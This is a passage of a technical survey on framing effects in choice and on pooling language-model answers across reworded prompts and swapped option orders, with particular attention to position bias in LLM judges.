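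The designer decides how many prompts of each kind to include, and the theory provides no correct number. Bernheim and Rangel considered a rule of following the choice a person makes in most situations, but objected that anyone can multiply variations of a situation, so simply counting them is meaningless. They added that people may choose best in a rare frame. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) looks for ways to weight the tasks in a benchmark so that near-copies of a task don't distort the overall score. Weighting prompts the same way could partly correct for near-duplicates, but the designer would have to choose a measure of how similar two prompts are.

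### Consistent choosers

Suppose an internet company lets customers decide whether it may use their data. If they have to opt in, 40% give permission. If they have to opt out, 65% do. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020, ask what such figures reveal when each person chooses only once, under one policy. They assume that

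- a person's preference doesn't depend on the policy;
- chance decides who gets which policy;
- the default pushes nobody away from itself;
- people who would choose the same under both policies choose what they prefer.

The 40% of customers who opt in when the default is not to share would also have stayed in if sharing were the default. Likewise, the 35% who opt out when sharing is the default would not have opted in under the other policy. Together they make up the 75% of customers who choose consistently, and 40/75, or 53%, of that group prefer to share their data.

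We can't tell from these figures what the other 25% prefer, because they go along with either default. Anywhere from 40% to 65% of all customers could therefore prefer to share. Narrowing that range requires a further assumption, for example that inconsistent people have the same preferences as consistent people with the same observable traits, such as education. Another approach is to vary how carefully people choose, for instance through time pressure, and see what those who become consistent prefer. Inconsistent people may well have different preferences from the rest, since a default might mainly sway those with little at stake, and people who prefer one option may have more at stake than those who prefer the other. In pension data, Goldin and Reck found a strong positive relationship between how sensitive employees were to the default and how much they preferred to enroll.

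Without the assumption that making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it, the possible range in the data example widens to 5% to 100%. In other cases, most people may prefer one option even though most pick the other under both policies.

These results also apply to voting. If half the customers get each policy, 52.5% give permission. This is slightly closer to one half than the 53% among consistent choosers, because the inconsistent choosers split evenly. An equal split between two opposed frames always favors the same option as the consistent choosers, but by a smaller margin. Goldin and Reck note that the margin matters when a referendum with randomized wording needs more than a simple majority. An unequal split matters more, because it can reverse the majority. If only 30% of customers get the opt-out policy, 47.5% give permission.

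The assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences fails when people make the same mistake in every frame. In Goldin and Reck's example, people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and the default varies. Those who overvalue immediate money take the smaller payment whatever the default, so the analyst wrongly counts them as preferring it. Varying the default does not reveal this shared bias.

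### One model answering many questions

The main obstacle for Goldin and Reck is that they see each person in only one frame. They note that seeing each person in several frames would make the problem trivial for consistent choosers, except that the order of the frames may affect people's choices. This obstacle mostly disappears with a model, because a designer can ask every question in every frame, each in a separate call, and see which answers change. The designer then doesn't need to assume that making an option the default never pushes a chooser away from it.

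Randomness in a model's answers can make a unanimity test fail even when the model's usual answer is the same in every frame. If a model picks the train 97% of the time in each of ten frames, a test with one sample per frame fails about a quarter of the time. The test therefore has to use the model's usual answer in each frame, which takes several samples to find.

With a language model, a group of questions replaces the group of people, which changes what one can infer. The 53% above is a share of people who prefer one particular option. Different questions have different options, so a similar share makes sense only if the options have a feature in common, such as being cheaper. A designer could fit a ranking to the questions the model answers consistently and use it to infer preferences on the rest. If the model picks the train over the bus and the bus over the car in every frame, the ranking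 puts the train above the car even if the model's choice between those two changes with the frame.

Filling gaps this way assumes that one ordering underlies the answers. This may be reasonable within a frame, since *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found few cycles in models' choices between investments. The assumption is weaker across frames. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used fifty prompts to ask for choices between items, and measured how often items with a given feature won under each prompt. Some of the spread was sampling noise, but individual preferences did appear under some prompts and not others. This looks like Salant and Rubinstein's case of a separate ordering for each frame. A prompt that led models to favor the first-listed option among names was also likely to do so among cities, so asking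 about more items does little to average out a prompt's peculiarities.

However, a model that allows a separate ordering for every frame could end up explaining any pattern of choices. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022), which models one person's choices as a majority vote among several rankings that the person holds, cites an earlier result that any pattern of choices fits some collection of rankings. Such an explanation is not very useful unless it needs only a few rankings.

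Stricter models are useful because data can contradict them. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, assume that framing a product, for example with a "best-seller" label, raises the appeal of that product alone. In their example, product $a$ has 70% of the market when no product has a label, 45% when either one of two rivals has one, and 10% when both do. Each label alone takes 25 points from $a$, so under this assumption the two together can take at most 50 and leave it with at least 20%. No population of buyers with stable, label-dependent rankings could produce these numbers. A language model's pooled choices could fail a similar test, and a voting rule would still return a ranking.

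### When a frame carries information

Unanimity and voting over frames both assume that the frame is irrelevant to the choice. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logical equivalence doesn't guarantee this. A listener learns what a sentence states and that the speaker chose it over other sentences with the same content. Two frames are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

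*Framing Effects and Rationality* summarizes experiments showing that speakers choose their frames for a reason. They tend to mention what is more frequent than they expected. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of those with one black side described the result as black three times out of six, compared with 36% of those with five black sides.

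A listener can use this. Suppose someone considers the two dice equally likely and hears "black three times out of six". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the die has one black side is now

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 0.36} \approx 0.70$$

If the speaker had counted the white rolls instead, it would be 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. Similarly, a doctor who speaks of a treatment's mortality rate is probably talking about one with more deaths than usual, so a patient who becomes warier is not being irrational. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this account to ground beef. On the older view, "75% lean" brings up better associations than "25% fat", while on Sher and McKenzie's view, the "75% lean" label implies that beef is usually less lean.

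For choices between a sure option and a gamble, such as the classic problem about lives, Sher and McKenzie considered the evidence too limited to say whether information leaked by the wording matters. In a preliminary experiment, 81% of people who preferred the sure option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording was some evidence of the speaker's preference.

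The wording of a prompt can carry information when the user chose it. A traveler who writes "late one day in ten" may be worried about delays, and a good adviser would take that into account. If a template generates both that phrase and "on time nine days in ten", neither wording is evidence about the traveler, but the model may react as if a person had chosen it. Pooling answers across the two framings can cancel this false hint. A system that discards the user's message and keeps only a plain record of the options also loses any real hint in the user's wording. It could instead add the hint to the record as a fact, for instance that the traveler seems worried about delays, so that every prompt contains it.

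Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. Their example is a matchmaker who picks a man for one woman and a different man for another. The woman is part of the outcome, so the matchmaker's choices don't conflict. Goldin and Reck make the same point with the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer.

When it is unclear whether a feature belongs to the option or the frame, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf. A car's color stays the same whoever chooses, so it belongs to the option, while the time of the person's decision does not carry over to another chooser, so it can count as a frame. By this test, option order is a frame for a model, but the readers of a newspaper column are part of what the model chooses, because they are the same whoever writes the column. On that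 reading, the large shifts between tasks that Trhlik and colleagues measured need not be inconsistencies. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line in different places. Their relation can be computed either way, and comparing the results shows which rankings the disagreement affects.

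## Experiments that vote over rewordings of a question

On tasks with an answer key, pooling answers across several wordings of a question beat a typical single rewording in most experiments. Pooling beat the original prompt less often, usually by a few points, and did much worse than the original in one robotics experiment.

### Long documents, where samples miss the same evidence

Long documents are a hard case for self-consistency because models tend to overlook evidence in certain places, and every sample of a prompt has the evidence in the same place. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models, from 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen up to GPT-4o. The seven sets of summarizing and question-answering tasks had documents averaging 3,600 to 18,400 words. For each task they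 drew eight samples at a temperature of 1.0 and compared the combined answer with greedy decoding. They combined the samples by majority vote on the one multiple-choice set and had GPT-4o pick the best of the eight on the others.

Self-consistency significantly improved results in three of the 56 combinations of model and task set. It significantly worsened results in 13 if summaries are scored by GPT-4o's grades.

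A second experiment isolated the effect of position. Byerly and Khashabi gave models real user questions along with 10, 20 or 30 documents, and placed the only document containing the answer at the beginning, middle or end. With 30 documents, Qwen-2.5-7B was about 15 points less accurate when that document was in the middle. When the task was only to name the right document, accuracy fell steadily as that document moved later. In nearly 60% of cases with the right document at the end of 30, none of the eight samples named it, so no rule for choosing among them could help. Doubling the samples to 16 raised question-answering accuracy by less than a point. Putting the question before the documents, after them or on both sides changed accuracy by up to 20 points but didn't remove the effect of position.

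Shared errors explain why the vote didn't help, but they don't really explain why self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding, by 20 to 25 points on the document-naming task for two of the models. If every sample leans towards the same wrong document, greedy decoding should usually pick it too. The extra loss may come from the high temperature, which makes individual samples less accurate, or from GPT-4o's choices among the samples. Byerly and Khashabi also didn't pool answers over different document orders, which would vary the cause of the error.

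Newer models repeat their mistakes too. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three answers from a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about videos, against 78.5 for a single call. When the model was wrong, at least two of the three runs made the same mistake, such as counting one thing twice across two shots. Reasoning modes may make this worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

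### Early ways of combining wordings

Combining answers across different wordings is older than self-consistency. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) did it to find out which facts a model had learned. Models of that time filled in blanks, as in "DirectX is created by ...", and could fail to produce a fact they had learned when given one particular sentence. The paper collected other sentences for the same relation, some from existing text and some by paraphrasing, and combined the answers. Li and colleagues report that prompts that had been more accurate on held-out questions got more weight.

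*Ask Me Anything* (2022) combined answers from different prompts using weak supervision, which estimates from patterns of agreement how accurate each prompt is and which prompts tend to err together. The method therefore needs no answer key and doesn't count near-duplicate prompts as independent votes. With it, a model one-thirtieth the size of GPT-3 exceeded GPT-3's average score across 20 benchmarks. If all the prompts lead to the same error, the method still treats it as agreement.

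Majority voting doesn't work on free text, so a common substitute is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to all the others. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) found that this worked better on a text-simplification task when the candidates came from several prompts instead of one. Each prompt had its own typical answer, and raising the temperature only varied a single prompt's outputs around that answer.

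These methods mostly compared many calls with few, so some of the gain could have come from the extra calls. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, held the number of calls fixed. They asked a model to paraphrase a mathematics problem, divided 40 samples evenly among the paraphrases, and took a plain majority of all 40 answers. The original wording was not among the prompts. GPT-3.5 produced these accuracies:

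| Problems | Original wording, 40 samples | One paraphrase, 40 samples | Eight paraphrases, 5 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 76.3% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Algebra with answer options | 66.9% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Competition problems | 59.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% |
| College and high-school exams | 52.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% |

A single paraphrase scored about four points lower than the original on every set. Eight paraphrases together still did better than the original because their errors differed. On the grade-school problems, 11.7% of paraphrases raised the share of correct samples by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. For one problem, the share went from 5% to 100%.

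The gains are small. Three points on the grade-school set is nine problems out of 300. Llama 2 rose from 10.5% to 28.1% on the competition problems with eight paraphrases, but most of this gain didn't come from pooling, since a single paraphrase had already reached 24.6%. Zhou and colleagues also showed the model examples of paraphrases that had raised the share of correct samples by at least 30 points on other problems. This improved most of the results slightly, but it requires an answer key for those other problems. With GPT-4, this version gained zero to four problems per set of 100.

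### The same number of calls on recent models

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, ran a similar comparison on Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025. They took 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, image questions, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. One method sampled the same prompt repeatedly. Another used one additional call to write several paraphrases, then sampled each once at the same temperature. Both methods chose the answer by majority vote.

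The vote over paraphrases was 1.8 points more accurate than a single call on average, and it beat the vote over repeated samples on five of the six benchmarks. The largest gap between the two votes was 1.5 points, or six questions out of 400. The difference was statistically significant across the benchmarks, but the two votes did not use exactly the same number of calls. The paraphrase vote needed an extra call to write the paraphrases, and each method used two, four or six answers per question, whichever had done best on a separate sample.

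Kozodoi and colleagues also added typing errors to the questions. The answers then disagreed on 37.8% of questions, compared with 27.4% for paraphrases and 22.8% for repeated samples. But pooling them gained only 1.2 points over a single call. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor guide to which prompts to pool, probably because many of the extra answers were wrong.

Harder problems gave a different result. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a competition entry that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level problems, with up to eight attempts per problem. With the same prompt for every attempt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then replaced some of the eight copies of that prompt with prompts that recommended strategies such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Two mixes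 that kept several copies of the original prompt each solved 40, and an equal mix of four prompts solved 38. The three alternative prompts in the mixes solved 37, 39 and 36 when each was used for all eight attempts.

Nitarach concludes that more diversity means worse performance. Single runs can't show that when repeated runs of the same setup differ by this much, but they do suggest that mixing strategies brought no large gain. The proposed explanation is that errors were already uncorrelated, leaving nothing for different prompts to improve. The evidence for it is an estimate of the correlation between attempts, where $v$ of $N$ attempts are correct and $\hat p = v/N$:

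$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^{\,2}}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

All 19 estimates were negative, but substituting $v/N$ for $\hat p$ reduces the expression to $-1/(N-1)$ whatever the answers were. That gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.067 for sixteen, which are among the values Nitarach reports. The estimates therefore contain no information about the errors. It's more likely that the strategy prompts were weaker than the original and that their added variety didn't make up for it.

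*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites a stronger claim, that varying the prompt can't raise the ceiling of majority voting because errors stay just as correlated. The results on Claude 4.5 Haiku count against this as a general rule. Kozodoi and colleagues limit their recommendation to mid-tier models, and no comparably controlled test covers the strongest models of late 2026.

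### Models that paraphrase their own questions

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often this happens in 13 models, from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They used greedy decoding so that differences came from the wording, not from sampling. For up to 47% of questions, depending on the model and the set, some wordings gave a correct answer and others didn't. In some cases, at least one wording worked for an additional 30% of questions.

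A majority vote over the wordings recovered little of this loss. It was less accurate than the original wording alone in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and question set, more accurate in eight and equal in five. On the grade-school problems, the vote was more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 89.7% over the wordings and reached 93.6% with the vote, against 94.0% for the original. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that most of the models get wrong, the vote was less accurate than the average wording for 11 of the 13, as the jury theorem predicts.

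The scoring probably understates how well voting would work in practice. On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues labeled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted and took the most common label. A model that gave the right answer to two wordings and three different wrong answers to three others would be scored incorrect, although a vote over the answers themselves would pick the right one.

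They also tried a method without a vote, in which the model writes several paraphrases of the question and then answers once with all of them in view. On SimpleQA, six of the seven models tested gave more correct answers this way. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% correct to 41.8%, with almost no change in wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. For some models, the paraphrases seem to have encouraged guessing more than recall.

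Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Rephrasing to Remember*, combined the wordings inside the model. Their method, SELF-COLLAB, has a model write up to two paraphrases of a question and then builds a single answer token by token:

1. Compute the probabilities of the next token separately for each wording.
2. Average the probabilities across the wordings.
3. Add the most probable token to the answer under every wording, and repeat.

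With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-14B correctly answered 33.5% of questions that require linking several facts when given the original wording, and 39.5% when its probabilities were averaged across wordings. Answering each paraphrase separately gave only 30.0%, so the paraphrases were again weaker prompts than the original but helped when pooled. Averaging a prompt's probabilities with identical copies changes nothing, so the whole gain comes from the different wordings. Guo and colleagues didn't compare the method with a vote over repeated samples, which might also have helped.

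To see what decides the result, they drew sets of five paraphrases from a larger collection and counted how many in each set produced the right answer alone. Across four model sizes, pooling the five gave the right answer about 4% of the time when none did, 21 to 36% when one did, 54 to 67% when two did and 80 to 95% when three did. With one to three good paraphrases, pooling succeeded more often than their share of the set (20, 40 or 60%), but the number of good ones mattered most. More varied sets did somewhat better, though there was little further gain among the most varied.

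### A robot policy trained on one wording per task

Li and colleagues designed the sharpest test of paraphrase voting. They mainly tested OpenVLA, a policy adapted from a 7-billion-parameter language model to control a robot arm. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the arm's next movement. The version they used was fine-tuned on ten tasks, each with one fixed instruction, and the standard benchmark repeats those instructions verbatim. One task is to pick up the black bowl between a plate and a ramekin and put it on the plate.

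Movements are continuous, so the system executed the medoid, the proposed movement closest overall to the others. Averaging a grasp from the left with one from the right would risk a collision. Each condition covered 250 simulated episodes with the same starting positions.

| Instructions given to the policy | Calls per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The training instruction | 1 | 85.6% |
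| The training instruction, four samples | 4 | 86.4% |
| The training instruction and three paraphrases | 4 | 68.8% |
| One paraphrase, four samples | 4 | 58.0% |
| Three paraphrases, using the one the policy is most confident in | 3 | 57.6% |
| Three paraphrases, medoid | 3 | 53.2% |
| One paraphrase | 1 | 47.6% |

A single rewording lowered the score by 38 points. A vote over three paraphrases recovered 5.6 of them, which could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 12.0. A vote over four samples of one paraphrase recovered 10.4, with an interval from 4.8 to 16.0. Because the votes differed in size, the gap between them is weak evidence about which kind is better. Both still scored about 30 points below the training instruction. Each vote removed some of the noise but left the bias that the paraphrases shared.

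Adding the training instruction to the vote helped, but less than using it alone. The medoid rule chose the training instruction's movement at 28% of steps, hardly more than the 25% expected by chance, and on the other steps the arm followed a paraphrase. The policy's confidence was not a much better guide, favoring the training instruction at 37% of steps.

Retraining nearly removed the loss. Li and colleagues took the policy's original demonstrations, replaced the instructions with 210 different phrasings, and continued training for 2,000 steps. They trained a control for the same number of steps on the original instructions. Given paraphrased instructions, the policy trained on paraphrases completed 83.6% of tasks and the control 50.8%. On more conversational phrasings that neither had seen, they completed 83.6% and 56.4%. Success on the original instructions fell to 81.6% for the policy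 trained on paraphrases and 82.8% for the control, so the small drop came from further training and not from the paraphrases. The retraining took about an hour, whereas a vote over four instructions multiplies the calls at every step. When Li and colleagues added the vote to the policy trained on paraphrases, it neither reduced success nor measurably improved it.

The OpenVLA result is extreme compared with what to expect from a language model, because one string per task worked better than every alternative. Language models train on enormous amounts of text in which most questions appear in many forms, so the wordings of a question are roughly comparable prompts. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-3.5's score by about four points in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, and in the larger study by Faghih and colleagues, average accuracy over the wordings never differed from accuracy on the original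 by more than 7.3 points. A language model fine-tuned on a single template might be a closer parallel to OpenVLA, and could lose far more when users write in their own words.

A system can also lose little to rewording because it ignores the wording. OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger relative of OpenVLA, lost only one point to rewording on these tasks. But when Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene, it still completed the original task 74.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for OpenVLA. It was mostly acting on what it saw, so rewording had little effect. On another set of tasks, where the scene gives no clue to the goal, the wrong instruction reduced both policies' success rates to zero, and paraphrasing lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 10.4 points and OpenVLA's by 36.8. The retrained OpenVLA passed the wrong-instruction check, completing the original task in only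 2.8% of episodes.

### Rewordings that change the question

If a paraphrase changes the question, the model answers a different question, and that answer counts as an error in the vote. Li and colleagues used a model to check their rewordings, and it caught some subtle changes in meaning, such as replacing "place", which implies care, with "drop". Between 91% and 98% of the rewordings passed, depending on their type.

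A single researcher, who knew the hypotheses but did not see each rewording's type, judged that 78 of the 240 rewordings had changed the task. The test was whether a robot doing exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the rewording said. Although this is one person's judgment, about a third is a lot for a filter designed to be strict to miss. The selection step may have increased the share, since the researchers kept the candidates that differed most from one another.

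The paraphrases that altered the meaning don't explain the main result. When Li and colleagues counted only the episodes with equivalent paraphrases, OpenVLA lost 35.7 points instead of 38.0. Sentence structure mattered more. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its score by 14.8 points, while restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0. One restructured instruction stated that there is a black bowl in that spot and that "its new spot is on the plate". On the tasks where only the instruction identifies the goal, OpenVLA did lose more on altered paraphrases than on equivalent ones, 55.8 points against 31.8. In the original set of tasks, the retrained policy did nearly as well on altered paraphrases as on equivalent ones. It may have learned to overlook real differences, or the labels may have been too strict, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

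Faghih and colleagues used more filters and got better results. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, asked a model whether the two questions were requests for exactly the same information, and used another model to check that each question logically implied the other. Human annotators then judged 92 to 98% of about 1,250 pairs equivalent, depending on the benchmark. Factual questions may be easier to reword than instructions about which of two bowls to pick up, so the two studies' figures don't show which filtering method is better.

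Guo and colleagues found that their smallest models often produced meaningless tokens or copied the worked examples from the prompt when paraphrasing. With five worked examples, Qwen3-0.6B answered 27.0% of simple factual questions correctly from the original wording and 12.5% after pooling. A stronger model could write the paraphrases instead. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's paraphrases generally improved the results of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but not Llama 2's results on the exam questions.

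### When rewording helps

A vote over rewordings improves accuracy when the prompts are of similar quality and fail on different questions. Suppose three wordings of a set of yes-or-no questions each give the right answer 70% of the time. If they fail on the same questions, the vote is also right 70% of the time. If their failures are independent, it is right 78% of the time. If no two ever fail on the same question, it is always right. But suppose one wording is right 70% of the time and the other two 40%. With independent failures, the vote is right about half the time, so the best wording alone would be more accurate.

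With an answer key, a designer can test a sample of questions to measure how accurate each wording is and how often different wordings fail on the same question. The designer can then drop the weak wordings and decide whether voting over the rest improves accuracy enough to justify the extra model calls. A question about the model's own preferences has no answer key, so the designer can see that two wordings lead to different choices but not which wording is the weaker prompt.

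## Experiments that reorder the options

Neither order of a pair of options is better than the other, so a system does not need to work out which prompt is weaker. It can ask in both orders and weight the results equally, which evaluators call order swapping. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) credits order swapping to a 2023 study of judge models by Zheng and colleagues.

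### Separating preference from position

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, treat each verdict of a judge model as a margin in favor of the answer in the first slot. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for one of two answers, and $b$ the pull of the first slot, which is negative if the judge leans towards the second. With the preferred answer first and then second, the margins are

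$$v_{\text{forward}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{reversed}} = -q + b$$

The preference changes sign because the answer has moved to the other slot, but the pull keeps its sign because it depends on the slot. Half the difference between the margins is therefore $q$, and half their sum is $b$.

The simplest scale for this is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% probability of the first choice, 1 to 73% and −1 to 27%.

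Suppose a judge would pick the better of two answers 60% of the time without position bias, which is log-odds of 0.4, and that being listed first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds. When the better answer comes first, its log-odds are 1.4 and it wins 80% of the time. When it comes second, they are −0.6 and it wins 35% of the time. With the better answer always second, a majority vote of 101 samples picks the worse answer about 99.9% of the time. Averaged over both orders, the better answer wins 58% of the time, and a majority vote of 100 samples, 50 in each order, picks it about 96% of the time.

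If the pull is the same in both orders, the average always favors the answer the judge prefers, but a strong pull leaves only a small margin. With a pull of 3, the better answer averages 52%. The system then needs about 380 votes to pick it 95% of the time, compared with about 85 when the pull is 1.

The pull may also depend on the answers. Suppose it is 2 when the better answer comes first and 3 when the worse one does, perhaps because the worse answer opens with a confident summary that sways a judge more when read first. The better answer then wins 92% of the time in one order and 7% in the other, which averages 49%. Swapping therefore picks the wrong answer, and extra votes only make that more certain. Taking half the difference between the margins also fails, giving a preference of −0.1 instead of 0.4. In general, the swap gets the sign wrong when the pull towards the worse answer exceeds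 the pull towards the better one by more than $2q$.

The mistake would not be visible from the two verdicts, because a judge with a constant bias of 2.5 and a slight preference of 0.1 for the worse answer would produce the same percentages.

An experiment by Gondara and colleagues suggests that some judges' pull towards one slot depends on the answers. Three judges compared 500 answers with a reference answer in both orders, on a five-step scale from +2 for a strong win by the first slot to −2 for a strong win by the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B both had a pull of −0.33, towards the second slot, while Nemotron 3 Nano had a pull of +0.89, towards the first. In another 4,000 comparisons, the two answers were identical, so any verdict except a tie could come only from position. Nemotron declared a tie 42.3% of the time, and its average verdict was +0.92, close to its pull with different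 answers. DeepSeek declared a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen 99.6%. Identical texts are easy to recognize, but these results do mean that the pull of these two judges appears mainly when the answers differ.

### Rules for combining the two verdicts

Three common rules handle the examples above differently:

| | Pull of 1 in both orders | Pull of 2 with the better answer first, 3 with the worse first |
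|---|---|---|
| Better answer's share when first | 80% | 92% |
| Better answer's share when second | 35% | 7% |
| Average of the two shares | 58%, better answer wins | 49%, worse answer wins |
| Tie if the majorities disagree | tie | tie |
| Ranking model with an order term | 60%, better answer wins | 48%, worse answer wins |

Declaring a tie ignores the size of each majority, which was enough to identify the better answer in the first example. In the second example, declaring a tie avoids a mistake that the other two rules make.

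The rule often gives one point for a win in both orders, half a point for a disagreement and nothing for a loss in both orders. With a single sampled verdict per order, this is the same as averaging. In the first example, the better answer wins both times in 28% of cases and the verdicts disagree in 59%, so the expected score is again 58%. The two rules differ when each verdict is a majority or comes from greedy decoding. Gondara and colleagues scored models this way with greedy decoding, and point out that a judge whose verdicts disagree more often moves every win rate closer to one half. Win rates from different judges are therefore not comparable.

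A tie recorded because the judge's verdicts disagree across orderings can also mean either that the judge finds the answers equally good or that its preference is weaker than its position bias. Some surveys of model preferences treat such disagreement as indifference. Letting the judge answer "tie" helps to separate the two cases. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that no statistical method can recover from forced choices between two answers how often a rater would have called a tie.

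Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, replace the averaging with a ranking model. In this model, each answer $i$ has a score $s_i$ for a given judge, and the judge has one order effect $b$. The log-odds that the judge picks answer $i$ over answer $j$ are

$$s_i - s_j + a\,b$$

where $a$ is 1 if answer $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. They show that averaged probabilities do not generally fit a ranking model without the order term. Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the pull is 2. Averaged over both orders, an answer beats the next one down 61% of the time, and the top answer beats the bottom one 74% of the time. In log-odds, one step is worth 0.45 and two steps are worth 1.05, although a ranking model requires two steps to be worth 0.90. The averages still put the three answers in the right order. The distances are wrong, however, and a leaderboard that turns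 win rates into ratings relies on those distances.

A model with an order term doesn't always need both orders of every pair. Suppose a judge sees answer 1 before answer 2, answer 2 before answer 3, and answer 1 before answer 3. Adding the log-odds of the first two comparisons and subtracting those of the third cancels the scores and leaves $b$, the pull towards the first slot. Cai and colleagues prove that this pull can be separated from the scores if the comparisons link all the answers and include a loop where the scores cancel but a nonzero multiple of $b$ remains. The shortest such loop is a pair shown in both orders. If every answer is instead compared only with a single reference answer that always comes second, there is no loop, and a pull towards the first slot looks the same as a weak reference answer. Skipping the reversed orders assumes that the judge's pull is the same for all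 pairs, which the comparisons by DeepSeek and Qwen cast doubt on.

When a system neither swaps the order of the answers nor models its effect, position can determine many of its selections. Gondara and colleagues ran a tournament that compared each pair of candidate answers once, with the earlier-listed answer always in the first slot. In groups of four, DeepSeek selected the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron selected the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time. Each position should have won about 25% of the time, because list order was almost unrelated to quality. Even so, models fine-tuned on the answers chosen by DeepSeek's tournament beat models fine-tuned on random answers under three of four evaluation judges when half the prompts were kept for training. Gondara and colleagues did not repeat this test with Nemotron's more biased selections.

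### How large the bias is now

Recent measurements of position bias seem to contradict each other. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing them all 15 pairs in both orders. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, along with older and smaller models. A pair counted as inconsistent if swapping the order changed the judge's verdict on the two answers. Depending on the judge, 7% to 28% of pairs were inconsistent when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and 25% to 57% were when all six came from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate in both cases.

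These rates include randomness as well as position bias. A judge with no position bias that picks the better answer 60% of the time would contradict itself on 48% of pairs if it sampled each verdict separately. Feng and colleagues found that the scores changed little across temperature settings, which suggests that sampling was not the main source of the inconsistency. People did not do much better on a sample of 50 questions. They were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones, but these figures include disagreement between people because a different person judged each order.

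Feng and colleagues also counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for a judge's 30 verdicts per question to fit a single ranking with ties. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder pairs, the average was 4.1. A quarter of its 15 pairs were inconsistent, meaning the verdict changed when the order was swapped. Each of those pairs needs at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1. Contradictions between different pairs were therefore rare among the verdicts that held in both orders, which gives some support for treating the inconsistent pairs as ties.

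Zhang and colleagues found a far stronger effect in one judge. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared pairs of summaries in both orders at temperature zero, replying with only a single letter. All three favoured the second summary. In the log-odds units of the worked example, which are twice the units that Zhang and colleagues use, the bias was about 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini, 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.2 for DeepSeek. With two equally good summaries and no ties, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second about 99% of the time. In 908 pairs, its verdict depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one.

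Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) that this bias had almost disappeared from five newer judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. For 439 questions, they measured the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers, then subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the original prompt. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for the newer judges, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. They counted a judge as biased only if the whole 95% interval lay above 5 points, so a small effect may remain.

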